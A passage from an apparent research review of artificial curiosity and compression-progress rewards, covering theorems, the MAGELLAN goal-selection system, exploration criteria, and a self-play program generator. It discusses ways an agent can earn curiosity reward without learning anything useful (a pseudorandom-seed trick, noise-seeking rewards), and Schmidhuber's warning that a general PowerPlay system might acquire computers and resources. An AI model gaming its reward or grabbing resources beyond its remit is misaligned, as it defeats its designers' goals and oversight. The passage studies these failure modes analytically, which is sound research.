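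The expected saving is larger under the algorithmic prior because it gives more weight to strings that will turn out to be simple. Far fewer strings have a final description of 300 bits than of 499, but each is more likely by about the same factor. All final lengths in between are therefore roughly equally likely, and the average saving is half the room for further compression. Under the length prior, most of the probability falls on the many strings that barely compress any further, and the average saving is two bits. The counting theorem is not precise enough to distinguish such a small drop, so the entry means only "very little".

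The quadratic advantage that Herrmann and Schmidhuber emphasize makes little difference. A factor of 22,000 is about 2^14, so the algorithmic prior offsets only about 14 extra bits of gap. After a gap of 100, the expected saving is still negligible.

The speed prior predicts almost no further progress after even a short gap, because any later drop would need a running time further along the Busy Beaver scale, and the penalty for that extra time outweighs everything else. Herrmann and Schmidhuber concede that this is partly an artefact of the scale, and they expect a milder decline with realistic running times.

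The same scale makes the whole theorem remote from practice. Every computation that a physical computer could finish lies near the bottom of the scale, and moving a few marks higher can turn a one-second computation into one that would outlast the universe. An engineer deciding whether to train for another week cannot translate that week into a gap on this scale.

### Two and a half billion small programs

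Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, each of which can in principle compute anything a computer can.

| System | How it works | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | read the first letter of a word, delete the first two letters and add others at the end | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | a cellular automaton with a row of 512 cells | about 34 million |
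| Brainfuck | a programming language with eight one-character instructions, of which they used seven | about 2.3 billion |

They stopped any program still running after 100,000 steps. Many outputs came from several programs of different lengths and speeds, so they could draw the actual curve of shortest program length against running time for each of these outputs. They then calculated how much further the curves dropped on average after a given number of steps without progress, weighting the outputs by each prior.

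In all three systems, the longer the curve had been flat, the less it dropped afterwards. The algorithmic prior again predicted more progress than the length prior. The main difference from the theory was that the speed prior no longer ruled out further progress. In Rule 110, its forecast was close to the algorithmic prior's, because patterns there need some time to develop and no program finishes very quickly.

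The experiments confirm the direction of the effect in ordinary running times, but they don't confirm the formula, because they measure the gap in steps while the theorem uses marks on the Busy Beaver scale. The programs, with at most 25 bits for Rule 110 and 11 instructions for Brainfuck, were too small for any curve to show a long series of discoveries. No program ran beyond 100,000 steps, so the experiments missed any later drop, which may explain part of the decline after long gaps.

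### Estimating progress on 25,000 goals

Practical systems usually assume that an agent will keep improving at tasks where it has recently improved. But recent improvement is hard to measure when there are thousands of tasks. Testing each of 25,000 tasks once per 1,000 training attempts would take 25 test attempts for every training attempt. A system that measures improvement only on the tasks it practises avoids these extra tests, but it does not detect when practice on one task improves another.

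*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to estimate the progress instead. The agent is a small language model that acts in a text-based world. A second copy of the model reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of success, learning from the agent's latest 5,000 attempts. The system estimates progress by comparing this prediction with that of an earlier saved version. If the current version gives a goal a 50% chance and the version from 100 updates ago gave it 20%, the estimated progress is 0.3. A fall from 50% to 20% also counts as 0.3, so the agent returns to goals it is forgetting. It practises goals in proportion to these estimates, and picks some at random. Because the predictor represents similar goals in similar ways, learning to grow a lion also changes its estimate for a coyote.

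Useful goals are rare in the test world. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects, and 80% are impossible, such as growing a cucumber where there is no water. Another 16% only require picking something up. About one goal in a thousand is to grow a carnivore. To do this, the agent has to water a plant, feed it to a herbivore and feed the herbivore to the carnivore, which takes at least ten actions.

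After 500,000 attempts, the agent with MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goals. Agents that practiced goals at random or kept a separate record for each goal did not. A fourth agent, which used groups of goals that people had sorted in advance, learned even faster, mainly because all the impossible goals were in one group and it could easily avoid them.

Gaven and colleagues also checked the predictions on goals the agent had never practised. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and actual success rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

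| Goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record per goal | Groups made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

A method that keeps a separate record for each goal has no data on a new goal, so it always predicted failure on new goals. Its predictions for carnivores were correct only because its own agent never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN's predictions were least accurate for carnivores, the hardest goals.

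These errors concern what the agent can do now. The system also assumes that recent progress will continue, and the evidence for this is indirect, in that the agent that relied on the assumption learned more. The assumption doesn't help when the agent has made no recent progress on any goal. In one test, the team replaced all the goals when the agent had mastered the easy ones and was improving at nothing else. Every goal then had an estimated progress of zero, and the method with ready-made groups found something new to learn sooner. When the team instead replaced the goals while the agent was just learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN recognized the new carnivore goals, kept practising them, and did about as well as the method with ready-made groups.

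### Large progress or recent progress?

MAGELLAN favours the goals with the largest recent change. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite it as an example of a practice their theorem does not support. In their analysis, the time since the last drop matters most, and the size and number of past drops hardly matter as long as the drops were not tiny.

The two rules often agree, because MAGELLAN also disregards old progress. It estimates zero progress for a goal that last improved before the earlier version of the predictor. The rules disagree when, for example, one task improved by 40 percentage points soon after that version and then stopped improving, while another has just improved by 3. MAGELLAN would practise the first task far more often, while the recency rule would choose the second.

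The better choice probably depends on how learning proceeds. If success rates climb smoothly over many attempts, a steep climb is a good sign that further improvement is possible. If progress comes in separate discoveries, the size of the last one may be of little use in predicting the next. A drop in the theoretical curve is certain, but a 3-point improvement in a measured success rate may be due to chance, so a practical system needs to count a change as progress only above some minimum size. Herrmann and Schmidhuber recommend tracking how recently "substantial" progress occurred. Neither team has compared the two rules on the same tasks.

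Both rules could also use the content of a problem. An experienced researcher may recognize a promising question before making progress on it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that such knowledge amounts to a more specific prior. An agent that knows a string contains a lot of noise should expect the string's curve to flatten early, and one that knows it encodes a mathematical proof might expect many drops. MAGELLAN does something comparable when it applies its estimates to similarly worded goals.

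### What kind of world keeps yielding progress?

Under the priors in the theorem, a long record of success adds almost nothing to a string's prospects. A string whose curve has dropped fifty times at regular intervals has about the same prospects as one whose curve has dropped once, if the last drop was equally recent. This seems wrong for many real subjects. After a century of steady discoveries in a field, few people would expect them to stop abruptly.

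Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore suggest asking instead what the world must be like if past progress does reliably predict future progress. They think it would need regularities at many levels, so that each discovery uncovers new puzzles. They give living things, weather and climate as natural examples, and the Mandelbrot set (an endlessly detailed geometric figure) and the Game of Life (a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules) as artificial ones.

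The artificial examples, such as the Mandelbrot set, fit poorly with the Busy Beaver scale applied to them. A few lines of code can draw the set to any chosen resolution, so nearly all the progress on that scale happens right at the start. If people keep finding new patterns in the picture, that must be because they have limited time or don't know the code. A theory of such worlds would have to include these limits.

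Herrmann and Schmidhuber leave open how to define a prior that favours objects with structure at many levels. Without such a prior, no theorem shows that an agent's progress will continue, even if it has been steady for years.

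## Can the reward be earned without learning what matters?

An agent can make steady progress that isn't worthwhile. In the language where copying carries only a small penalty, an agent could collect reward forever because of a quirk in how it scored descriptions. Reward can also come from real patterns in data that nobody would want to study.

### A hidden seed and a million bits

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk. An agent stores a long pseudorandom string that looks like noise to it, and later obtains the short seed that produced the string. It can then replace the string with the seed and the generator's code, and it is rewarded for the reduction in length as compression progress.

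Suppose the seed has 128 bits, the generator's code takes 2,000 bits and the string has a million bits. Without the seed, the agent has to store all of them, because trying every seed would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. With the seed, it needs 2,128 bits, so its reward is 997,872. The two rules on the second screen in the earlier example earned only 1,410. A billion bits of output from the same seed would earn about a thousand times as much as a million, although the agent would still have learned only 128 arbitrary bits and one piece of code.

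An agent could earn Schmidhuber's reward every day by using a machine that draws a secret seed, prints the output generated from it, and shows the seed the next morning. Each seed would reveal a new pattern that is easy to learn. The machine has to draw the seed because, if the agent chose it, the seed would already be in the agent's stored history and a good compressor would use it at once.

The trick depends on how the agent measures descriptions, because with unlimited time it would have a short one even without the seed. It could store the generator's code, a loop that tries every seed, and the first 150 bits of the string, which are enough to recognize the right seed. The table assumes the loop takes 100 bits of code and the generator produces one bit per step.

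| What the agent counts | Cost without the seed | Cost with the seed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, using only programs it has time to run | 1,000,000 | 2,128 | 997,872 |
| Length only, with unlimited time | 2,250 | 2,128 | 122 |
| Length plus the logarithm of running time | 2,385 | 2,148 | 237 |

Looks calculates that under the last measure, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the seed's length. This assumes an output so long that printing it takes about as much time as trying all the seeds. For an output of a million bits, the gain is somewhat larger, but still tiny compared with the gain in the first row. However, Schmidhuber's theory is meant for agents with limited time, and the first row applies to them.

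As a remedy, Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that pseudorandom strings have a weight of zero and books and pictures of faces have a positive one. This gives up much of the theory's appeal, because someone has to choose the weights in advance, as Lenat did for EURISKO. The weights also can't exclude all data that a short key unlocks. The Greek text on the Rosetta Stone helped scholars read Egyptian hieroglyphs, and few people would call that discovery worthless. Its value came from the content of the hieroglyphic texts, which the number of bits saved does not measure.

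Another of Looks's doubts about compression progress as an explanation of human taste concerns how people value future rewards. Standard theory multiplies a reward that is *t* days away by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number below 1. Experiments suggest that people and many animals instead divide it by roughly 1 + *t*, which is called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a reward of 50 is due on day 10 and one of 80 on day 12. On day 0, a hyperbolic discounter values them at 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and 80/13 ≈ 6.2, and plans to wait for the larger. On day 10 the values are 50 and 80/3 ≈ 27, so the same person takes the smaller reward. Under the standard rule with γ = 0.9, the larger reward has the higher value on both days.

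Under Schmidhuber's theory, someone looking at a complicated painting should move their attention in whatever order yields the most progress overall. A hyperbolic discounter cannot keep to that order because they are repeatedly tempted by quick discoveries. This leads Looks to conjecture that people most enjoy works that limit how fast they can be taken in, even if the total reward is smaller. This is a problem for the theory as psychology, but a machine's designer can avoid it by using the standard formula.

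### Which rewards are drawn to noise

An agent could instead seek information about which world it lives in. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an ideal agent with this as its only goal. The agent starts with a prior over a list of possible worlds, which may include every world whose probabilities a program can compute. After each observation, it updates its probabilities for these worlds by Bayes' rule, and its reward is the information gain from that update.

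Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely. A switch turns on a lamp in one world and does nothing in the other, while a coin lands heads half the time in both. The agent learns which world it is in the first time it presses the switch, a gain of one bit, and gains nothing from later presses. It never gains anything from flipping the coin, because the odds of heads are the same in both worlds.

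Now suppose the reward is surprise, −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what it observed. The first press still earns one bit and later presses earn nothing, but every coin toss also earns one bit, so the agent will toss the coin forever. The 1990 reward for prediction error has the same flaw, which occurs here even though the predictor is ideal. Orseau and colleagues showed this flaw for surprise and for a related reward based on squared probabilities. Surprise doesn't have this flaw if no possible world contains randomness, because every surprising observation then rules out some worlds.

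Information gain also gives an ideal agent little reason to use Rayhawk's machine. If the machine uses one fixed, unknown seed, the agent can gain at most 128 bits from it, and would gain nearly all of them from about the first 128 bits of output, before anyone reveals the seed. If the machine draws a new seed at random each day, the seeds are noise like the coin and bring no gain. But this agent needs unlimited computing time, and a practical version would face the same difficulty as the compressor in the first row of the table.

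Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Most learners do not achieve this, and an agent that always turns left usually learns nothing about what lies to the right. However, as Viteri and colleagues point out, the result depends on conditions on the prior and on how far ahead the agent looks, and it covers only what could still happen from the point the agent has reached. An agent that has gone through a one-way door may therefore learn to predict everything in the room it entered without learning anything about the room next door.

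### When one way of acting reveals more than another

Viteri and colleagues propose a test that does count such lost opportunities. It compares two policies (rules for choosing actions) by whether the experience gathered under one can substitute for the experience gathered under the other. For example, someone who has read a novel can summarize it, but someone who has read only the summary cannot reconstruct the novel.

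Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a fixed procedure can turn A's record of actions and observations into an imitation of B's. The procedure may use randomness, but it must be the same in every possible world. In each world, the imitations must have almost the same probabilities as B's real records. A may take longer than B to gather its experience, but the match must become arbitrarily close as A continues. If no such procedure can turn B's records into imitations of A's, A explores strictly better.

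Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display off. Play mode reveals nothing about this but keeps the display on. The display shows a digit the agent controls and a random colour, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

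Inspecting is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspected can reproduce the record of one that played by copying what it heard from the alarm and tossing coins for the colours. The agent that played cannot reproduce the inspector's answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or never ring at all. It can do no better than guess, with an error of 1/2.

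| What the agent is rewarded for | Does it inspect? |
|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations | no, if the total covers at least 64 steps |
| Surprising observations | no |
| Influence over future observations (called empowerment) | no |
| Information gain | yes, if the period is finite or later gains count for less |
| Absolute change in its probabilities | yes |

An agent rewarded for rare observations earns 1/√*n* when it sees something for the *n*th time. If it inspects, nearly everything it sees afterwards is a blank, so it earns at most about 21 over 100 steps. It can earn at least 25 by playing. The agent rewarded for surprise plays because the colours are random, and the one rewarded for influence plays because it can change the digit. None of these agents learns anything about the world from the display.

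The result for information gain changes if the agent sums its gains over infinite time without discounting. Viteri and colleagues give the alarm that never rings a probability of 1/2 and halve the probability for each further step of delay. The total expected gain is then two bits for every policy, so inspecting and playing tie. The inspector gets one bit at once and the rest later, while the player gets both bits gradually. After ten silent turns, the player puts the chance of a later alarm at about one in a thousand.

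Whether this tie is a failure depends on the standard. On average, the player ends up almost certain of the truth, but at any finite time it is badly wrong in some worlds where the alarm comes later. The new test requires accuracy in every possible world, however improbable, which a designer who trusts the prior might not need.

### Small steps that earn more than a complete answer

Inspection also scores highest when the reward is the absolute change in probabilities, summed over all worlds. This reward fails in another example, which has 16 equally likely worlds numbered by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth.

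| Total reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |

When the agent learns all four bits at once, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen each fall from 1/16 to 0, so the absolute changes add up to 15/8. Learning a single bit halves the number of remaining worlds and adds 1 to the reward. The agent therefore prefers learning three bits one at a time, for a reward of 3, to learning all four at once. The same can happen when a student gets a mark for every small revision of an opinion rather than for how much the opinion improved overall.

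Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain passes this test when there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent gives each world a positive probability. A policy that explores strictly better than another then has a higher total expected information gain over unlimited time. If some policy can imitate all others, the policies that can do so are exactly those that earn the most. The same results hold when the reward is the squared change in the agent's probabilities.

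With finitely many worlds, the average error limits the worst-case error. If the least likely world has probability *a* and the average error is ε, no world can have an error above ε/*a*. For example, with 16 equally likely worlds and an average error of 0.001, no world can have an error above 0.016. In the alarm example, the probabilities of the worlds fall towards zero, so there is no smallest one, and an error of 1/2 can persist in less and less likely worlds while barely affecting the average.

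The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find out everything. In a world with two unknown bits, where the first action reads one and makes the other unreadable, every policy misses one of the bits. The theorem is about the policies that would earn the most reward, and it doesn't show how an agent could find them.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds, but they show that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. In a small study of three-step policies, a simplified version did better than the squared change in 18 of 22 sets of worlds. They designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier test with criteria fixed in advance produced no wins.

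### Two buttons and one compressor

Viteri and colleagues prove a negative result for compression progress, using the two-button environment from the discussion of endless reward. A hidden bit determines which of two equally likely worlds the agent is in. On the first press, one button shows this bit and the other shows the result of a coin toss. After that, both buttons repeat what the agent saw first, so the agent can learn the hidden bit only on its first press.

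The compressor's language, its starting model and all its background knowledge are fixed before anyone decides which button shows the hidden bit. The proof then has three steps:

1. To the compressor, the hidden bit and the coin toss look alike, since each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A given policy therefore earns the same expected total reward whichever way the buttons are wired.
2. Some policy earns the highest possible total and always starts with the same button, say the left one.
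3. Wire the right button to the hidden bit. The policy still earns the highest possible total, but it never learns which world it is in.

So for every such compressor, there is a wiring under which at least one of the best policies learns nothing about the world. Other policies may press the right button and earn just as much. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular compressor fails under both wirings. It applies to ideal learners that always find the shortest descriptions and whose rewards are summed over unlimited time without discounting.

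The result depends largely on the assumption that the compressor doesn't know the wiring. An agent rewarded for information gain would choose correctly here, earning one bit for the right button and none for the left, but only because its list of possible worlds specifies which button shows the hidden bit. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that giving the compressor the same knowledge could change its rewards, and leave that comparison open. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that information gain is the better reward, but it does show that a score based only on how well a record compresses cannot always distinguish a bit that matters from one that doesn't.

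Unlike Rayhawk's objection, which applies only to an agent with too little time to search for the seed, the two-button result holds even with unlimited computing power. The harm also differs, because Rayhawk's agent earns an enormous reward for something worthless, while the two-button agent earns the same reward for a worthless bit as for a useful one.

### Which discoveries are safe to pursue?

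An agent can learn a great deal from an experiment that burns down the laboratory. Information gain and compression progress include no penalty for the damage, and PowerPlay's acceptance test does not check for it either. A designer who wants an agent to avoid dangerous discoveries has to add that condition.

Schmidhuber ends the PowerPlay paper by warning that a general version of the system might run programs that acquire more computers or other physical resources. He expects it to be harder to predict than a computer virus because it would keep changing as it invented new tasks. He compares its drive for greater problem-solving ability to the way many people seek power once their basic needs are met. Unchecked curiosity could also harm or destroy the system itself. The only safeguard he offers is advice to keep such a system off the internet.

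Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about the danger to the agent. Much reinforcement learning research assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. They drop this assumption and consider asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any world that a program can describe. This is a modest demand, since an agent stuck in a pit can meet it by eventually doing as well as possible inside the pit.

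The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any event you care to name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost most of its power to act. (They note that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had that ability.)

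The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it has jumped off a wall 1,000 times without benefit and decides never to jump again. A program can describe a world that has looked the same so far but in which the next jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent must do well in that world too, so it cannot stop jumping. The same applies to any behaviour that a program can describe and any situation that keeps recurring. If some behaviour has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

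One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he worried that he might be missing a huge benefit. An asymptotically optimal agent must resolve such questions.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster would happen, and it might take an astronomically long time. The theorem does not apply to an agent that rules out enough strange worlds in advance, for instance by assuming that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. It also does not cover PowerPlay or compression progress as such, since neither guarantees eventually optimal behaviour.

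Using curiosity to achieve asymptotic optimality can be dangerous. Two of the best-known asymptotically optimal designs explore in bursts, during which they seek information as the agent of Orseau and colleagues does. According to Cohen and colleagues, both end up destroyed or incapacitated even if a heaven exists. Orseau and colleagues prove that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But if an agent cannot tell in advance which action leads to a trap, it can only find out by trying.

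The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI may stop exploring. In a simplified example, one button always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives nothing but might, at some unknown time, start giving 1 forever. If the second button still gives nothing at step 100, an ideal Bayesian agent puts the chance that it ever will at about 1%. The agent never presses that button again, because the expected benefit is now smaller than the reward it would give up by not pressing the first. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world.

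Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human expert. Mentee is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects a period of exploring to yield more information. The rest of the time, it does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. The researchers prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps, it also outperformed a weak mentor.

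Curiosity thus determines when Mentee explores but not what it tries. A mentor may avoid many dangerous actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar. The same habit keeps the mentor away from unfamiliar actions that would be safe and valuable, so Mentee may never discover them.

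## Do self-made problems make a solver better at anything else?

A system that avoids noise and traps may still invent problems that prepare it only for more of its own problems. Schmidhuber expects the skills a PowerPlay solver accumulates to help with outside tasks, just as children seem to reuse skills from play when a teacher sets them a problem. But he concedes that self-made tasks may be useless for an outside task or even slow the search, and he calls for theory and experiments to find out when they help.

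### One store of skills, three outside tasks

The same store of skills can speed up one search, slow down another and leave a third unchanged. Suppose a program search starts with 16 equally likely instructions, so each takes 4 bits. The system then solves 16 tasks of its own and stores each solution as a new instruction. It now has 32 equally likely instructions, so each takes 5 bits. The table assumes that all programs run for the same time, so each extra bit doubles the search time.

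| Outside task | Program before | Program after | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize palindromes | 10 instructions, 40 bits | 4 instructions, 20 bits | about a million times faster |
| Sort a string | 10 instructions, 40 bits | 8 instructions, 40 bits | unchanged |
| Find prime numbers | 10 instructions, 40 bits | 10 instructions, 50 bits | about 1,000 times slower |

One of the stored instructions reverses a string, which is most of what a program must do to recognize palindromes. Another swaps two symbols, which shortens the sorting program just enough to make up for the longer instructions. None of the stored instructions helps with prime numbers, so they only give the search more useless options to try on that task.

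This trade-off is hard to avoid because the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. If they already add up to 1, the search can raise the weights of some programs only by lowering those of others. Self-made tasks therefore help when outside tasks need similar code. A designer can limit the slowdown on other tasks by running the old search and the new one side by side, each with half the computing time. The pair then takes at most twice as long as the faster search would alone.

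Schmidhuber describes two ways to use the store. A user can copy the current solver and let the search change the copy without checking that it still solves the recorded tasks. Or the user can occasionally add outside tasks to PowerPlay's list. The code for these tasks makes related self-made tasks easier to find, which should steer the system's inventions in a useful direction.

To Schmidhuber, the benefits of curiosity in the real world seem obvious. His 2010 paper suggests one reason. It describes the universe as regular and "apparently rather benign", with gravity working the same way on Jupiter and Mars. In such a world, a pattern learned in one place often applies in another. This is a good argument for exploring the world, but a weaker one for inventing puzzles that may have nothing to do with it.

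### Curiosity alongside an outside reward

Between 1991 and 2002, Schmidhuber and his colleagues tested several curious systems that also had an outside goal. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent's total reward is the outside reward plus the curiosity reward. Schmidhuber reports that agents could collect outside reward substantially faster when they were also rewarded for better predictions, for information gain or for winning bets against a second module.

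But he also points out that one can always build a world in which curiosity does harm. If food appears only in a dark, empty room, a curious agent may take longer to find it than an agent that wanders at random, because the curious agent leaves as soon as it can predict everything there.

These experiments also provide little evidence about transfer, because the agents explored the same world that contained the outside reward. They may have found the reward sooner just by visiting more places. PowerPlay's runs included no outside tasks. Language models that set each other problems improved on outside benchmarks, but self-play may partly have drawn out what they had already learned from vast amounts of human text.

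### Two networks that start from random weights

In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues published a much cleaner test. Their two networks both start with random weights and train only on material that one of them produces. Each round has three steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs.
2. A simulated computer runs each program and records the bytes it prints.
3. The learner, which predicts each byte from the ones before it, takes one training step on these outputs. The generator takes a step towards programs that earn more reward.

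The programs are in a variant of Brainfuck, the minimal language that Herrmann and Schmidhuber also used. The team added ten shortcuts for common operations to the language's eight basic instructions and made sure every string of instructions runs. For example, the machine ignores unmatched brackets, and a pointer that moves off one end of the memory reappears at the other. Programs can also read random bytes, so a single program can produce many different outputs.

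Both networks also train on programs from earlier rounds to reduce forgetting, and on slightly altered copies of programs that earned a reward. To keep these copies varied, the system sorts the originals into up to 36 groups by length and by how deeply their loops are nested, and draws evenly from them.

### Rewarding what the learner has begun to learn

The team first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. A program can earn this reward without containing any useful structure, by mixing random bytes into a predictable sequence. No learner can predict a random byte in fewer than 8 bits on average, so the program would keep earning the reward however long the learner trained. The 1990 curiosity design failed for the same reason when it faced a white-noise screen.

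The reward they chose instead depends on how the learner's weights have changed since the halfway point of training so far. In round 1,000, for example, it compares the current weights with those from round 500:

reward = | g · (old weights − current weights) |

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on a program's output (how the loss would change with each weight). The full formula also rescales each weight's contribution according to the training algorithm's step sizes.

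Suppose the learner has two weights, and we leave out the rescaling. The first weight has risen by 2 since the halfway point and the second has not changed, so the old weights minus the current ones are (−2, 0).

| The program's output | Gradient g | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| builds on what the learner has been learning | (−3, 4) | 6 |
| is unrelated to it | (0, 5) | 0 |
| is almost perfectly predictable already | (−0.01, 0) | 0.02 |
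| has become harder for the learner to predict | (3, 0) | 6 |

This reward is closer to Schmidhuber's compression progress than it looks. For small changes in the weights, the product is roughly the loss on the output under the old weights minus the loss under the current ones. Compression progress is the same kind of difference, but it covers the agent's whole history instead of one new output. Over half a training run, the weights may move too far for this approximation to be accurate. Because the reward uses an absolute value, the generator also earns a reward for output that the learner has become worse at predicting. MAGELLAN similarly returns to goals that its agent is forgetting.

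Cowsik and colleagues selected this reward after trying several at small scale. The table shows the loss, in bits per byte, of million-parameter networks on data they had never trained on. Lower is better, and giving every byte the same probability results in a loss of 8.

| Reward for the generator | Web text | Melodies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| Same, but looking back only one round | 6.39 | 3.35 | 7.22 |
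| Actual fall in loss after a training step | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| Chosen reward, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| No generator, only random programs | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |
| Chosen reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 11.00 | 10.59 |

The actual fall in loss is the most direct measure of progress in the table, but it worked much less well than the chosen reward. This does not refute the compression theory, because a single training step may be too short to reveal much. Some runs also went badly wrong under both short-term rewards, which lowered the average.

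The row with shuffled rewards is more surprising. Shuffling removes the connection between a program and its reward, yet these networks achieved about three quarters of the improvement over random programs on text and melodies, and over a third on photographs. Replaying and altering earlier programs may account for much of this, since drawing evenly from the 36 groups favours deeply nested loops whatever the rewards are. The choice of reward explains only part of the improvement, as in Absolute Zero, where an unrewarded proposer achieved most of the gain.

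### Falling loss on unfamiliar data

The main experiment used networks of several sizes and up to 34 billion bytes of training data. The team tested them on web text, small photographs, one-second speech recordings, the melodies of 40 well-known classical pieces, human DNA, program code and formal mathematical proofs. The team encoded all of this test data as bytes and did not adjust either network's weights to fit it.

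For each kind of data, Cowsik and colleagues took the lowest loss they had reached with a given amount of computing and fitted a power law with a floor:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing, and E is the level that the loss approaches but never reaches. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss approaches E. For text, α is 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the loss above E, and removing half of it takes about 280 times as much. The table compares the exponents with those other researchers found by training directly on the same kind of data.

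| Data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

Self-play can have a larger exponent and still predict the data worse, because its loss may fall quickly towards a high floor while direct training slowly approaches a much lower one. The exponents also depend on the encoding. When the team stored each pixel's red, green and blue values side by side, the exponent for the same photographs was 0.066 instead of 0.145.

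The DNA results show how simple the transferred knowledge can be. The files use only eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case. Assigning equal probability to all eight takes 3 bits per symbol instead of 8. Upper and lower case come in long runs, and using that pattern too brings the figure down to little more than 2. The million-parameter networks reached 2.29, which requires no knowledge of biology. On text, the same networks needed 5.34 bits per byte, whereas predicting from English character frequencies alone would take between 4 and 5. Larger networks did better, but low-level regularities like these probably account for much of the early improvement.

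For each network size, the team chose the learning rates, the batch size and one other setting by the average loss on two kinds of natural data, text and DNA. This could have inflated the results for those two. The team did not use photographs, melodies or speech for this tuning, so the results on them are stronger evidence of transfer.

### Random programs and hand-made grammars

To test whether any large supply of programs would have worked as well, Cowsik and colleagues trained learners on programs from a fixed prior, which draws instructions at random until it draws an end marker. The prior can produce every program the generator can, and favours short ones. Although the team tuned these learners in the same way, the learners' loss fell much more slowly as compute increased. Access to all programs is therefore not enough, and the system has to find the useful ones.

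The team also trained learners on text from random grammars. A grammar consists of rules for replacing symbols with strings. For example, if X becomes either "ab" or "aXb", the grammar produces ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Such nested patterns resemble those of sentences and program code, and learners trained on them predicted text and code better than the self-play learners did. The self-play learners were much better at predicting photographs, music and speech. Self-play transferred more broadly, but a designer who knows the target can still do better by choosing suitable training data.

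The generator also learned to write more useful programs over time. In the epiplexity test described earlier, new learners trained on collections that included later programs also predicted text, audio and photographs better, even though the amount of training data stayed the same.

### Fibonacci numbers without a teacher

Some of the generator's programs print well-known mathematical sequences. The program `+[.L>]`, for example, prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. It sets a memory cell to 1, then repeats a loop that prints the cell, adds three times its value to the next cell and moves there. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255, so the value after 243 wraps around to 217. The generator also produced programs for Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and for arithmetic, quadratic and cubic sequences.

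With 18 instructions and an end marker, the chance of drawing `+[.L>]` at random is one in 19^7, or about one in 900 million. Other programs print similar sequences, so the team drew 164 million random programs and searched their outputs for all five types. They found 1,526 arithmetic sequences and none of the other four types. At 1,024 programs per round, random drawing would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find the first example of any one of these four types, while the generator had found all four by round 512.

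The team added ten shortcuts to the language, including the instruction L, which multiplies by three. Random drawing used the same shortcuts, so the comparison is fair, but without them the program would have been longer and harder to find. Cowsik and colleagues believe that discovering such sequences helps explain why the loss fell faster, but they have not yet tested this by removing the sequences from training.

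### Six tasks learned from examples

A network's average loss can fall without the network being able to do anything new, so the team tested the learner on six tasks without further training. They presented each task as a series of examples, each with input bytes followed by the correct result, and the learner had to give the result for the last one.

| Task | What the learner has to produce |
|---|---|
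| Reversal | the input string backwards |
| Stack | the item added most recently among those not yet removed |
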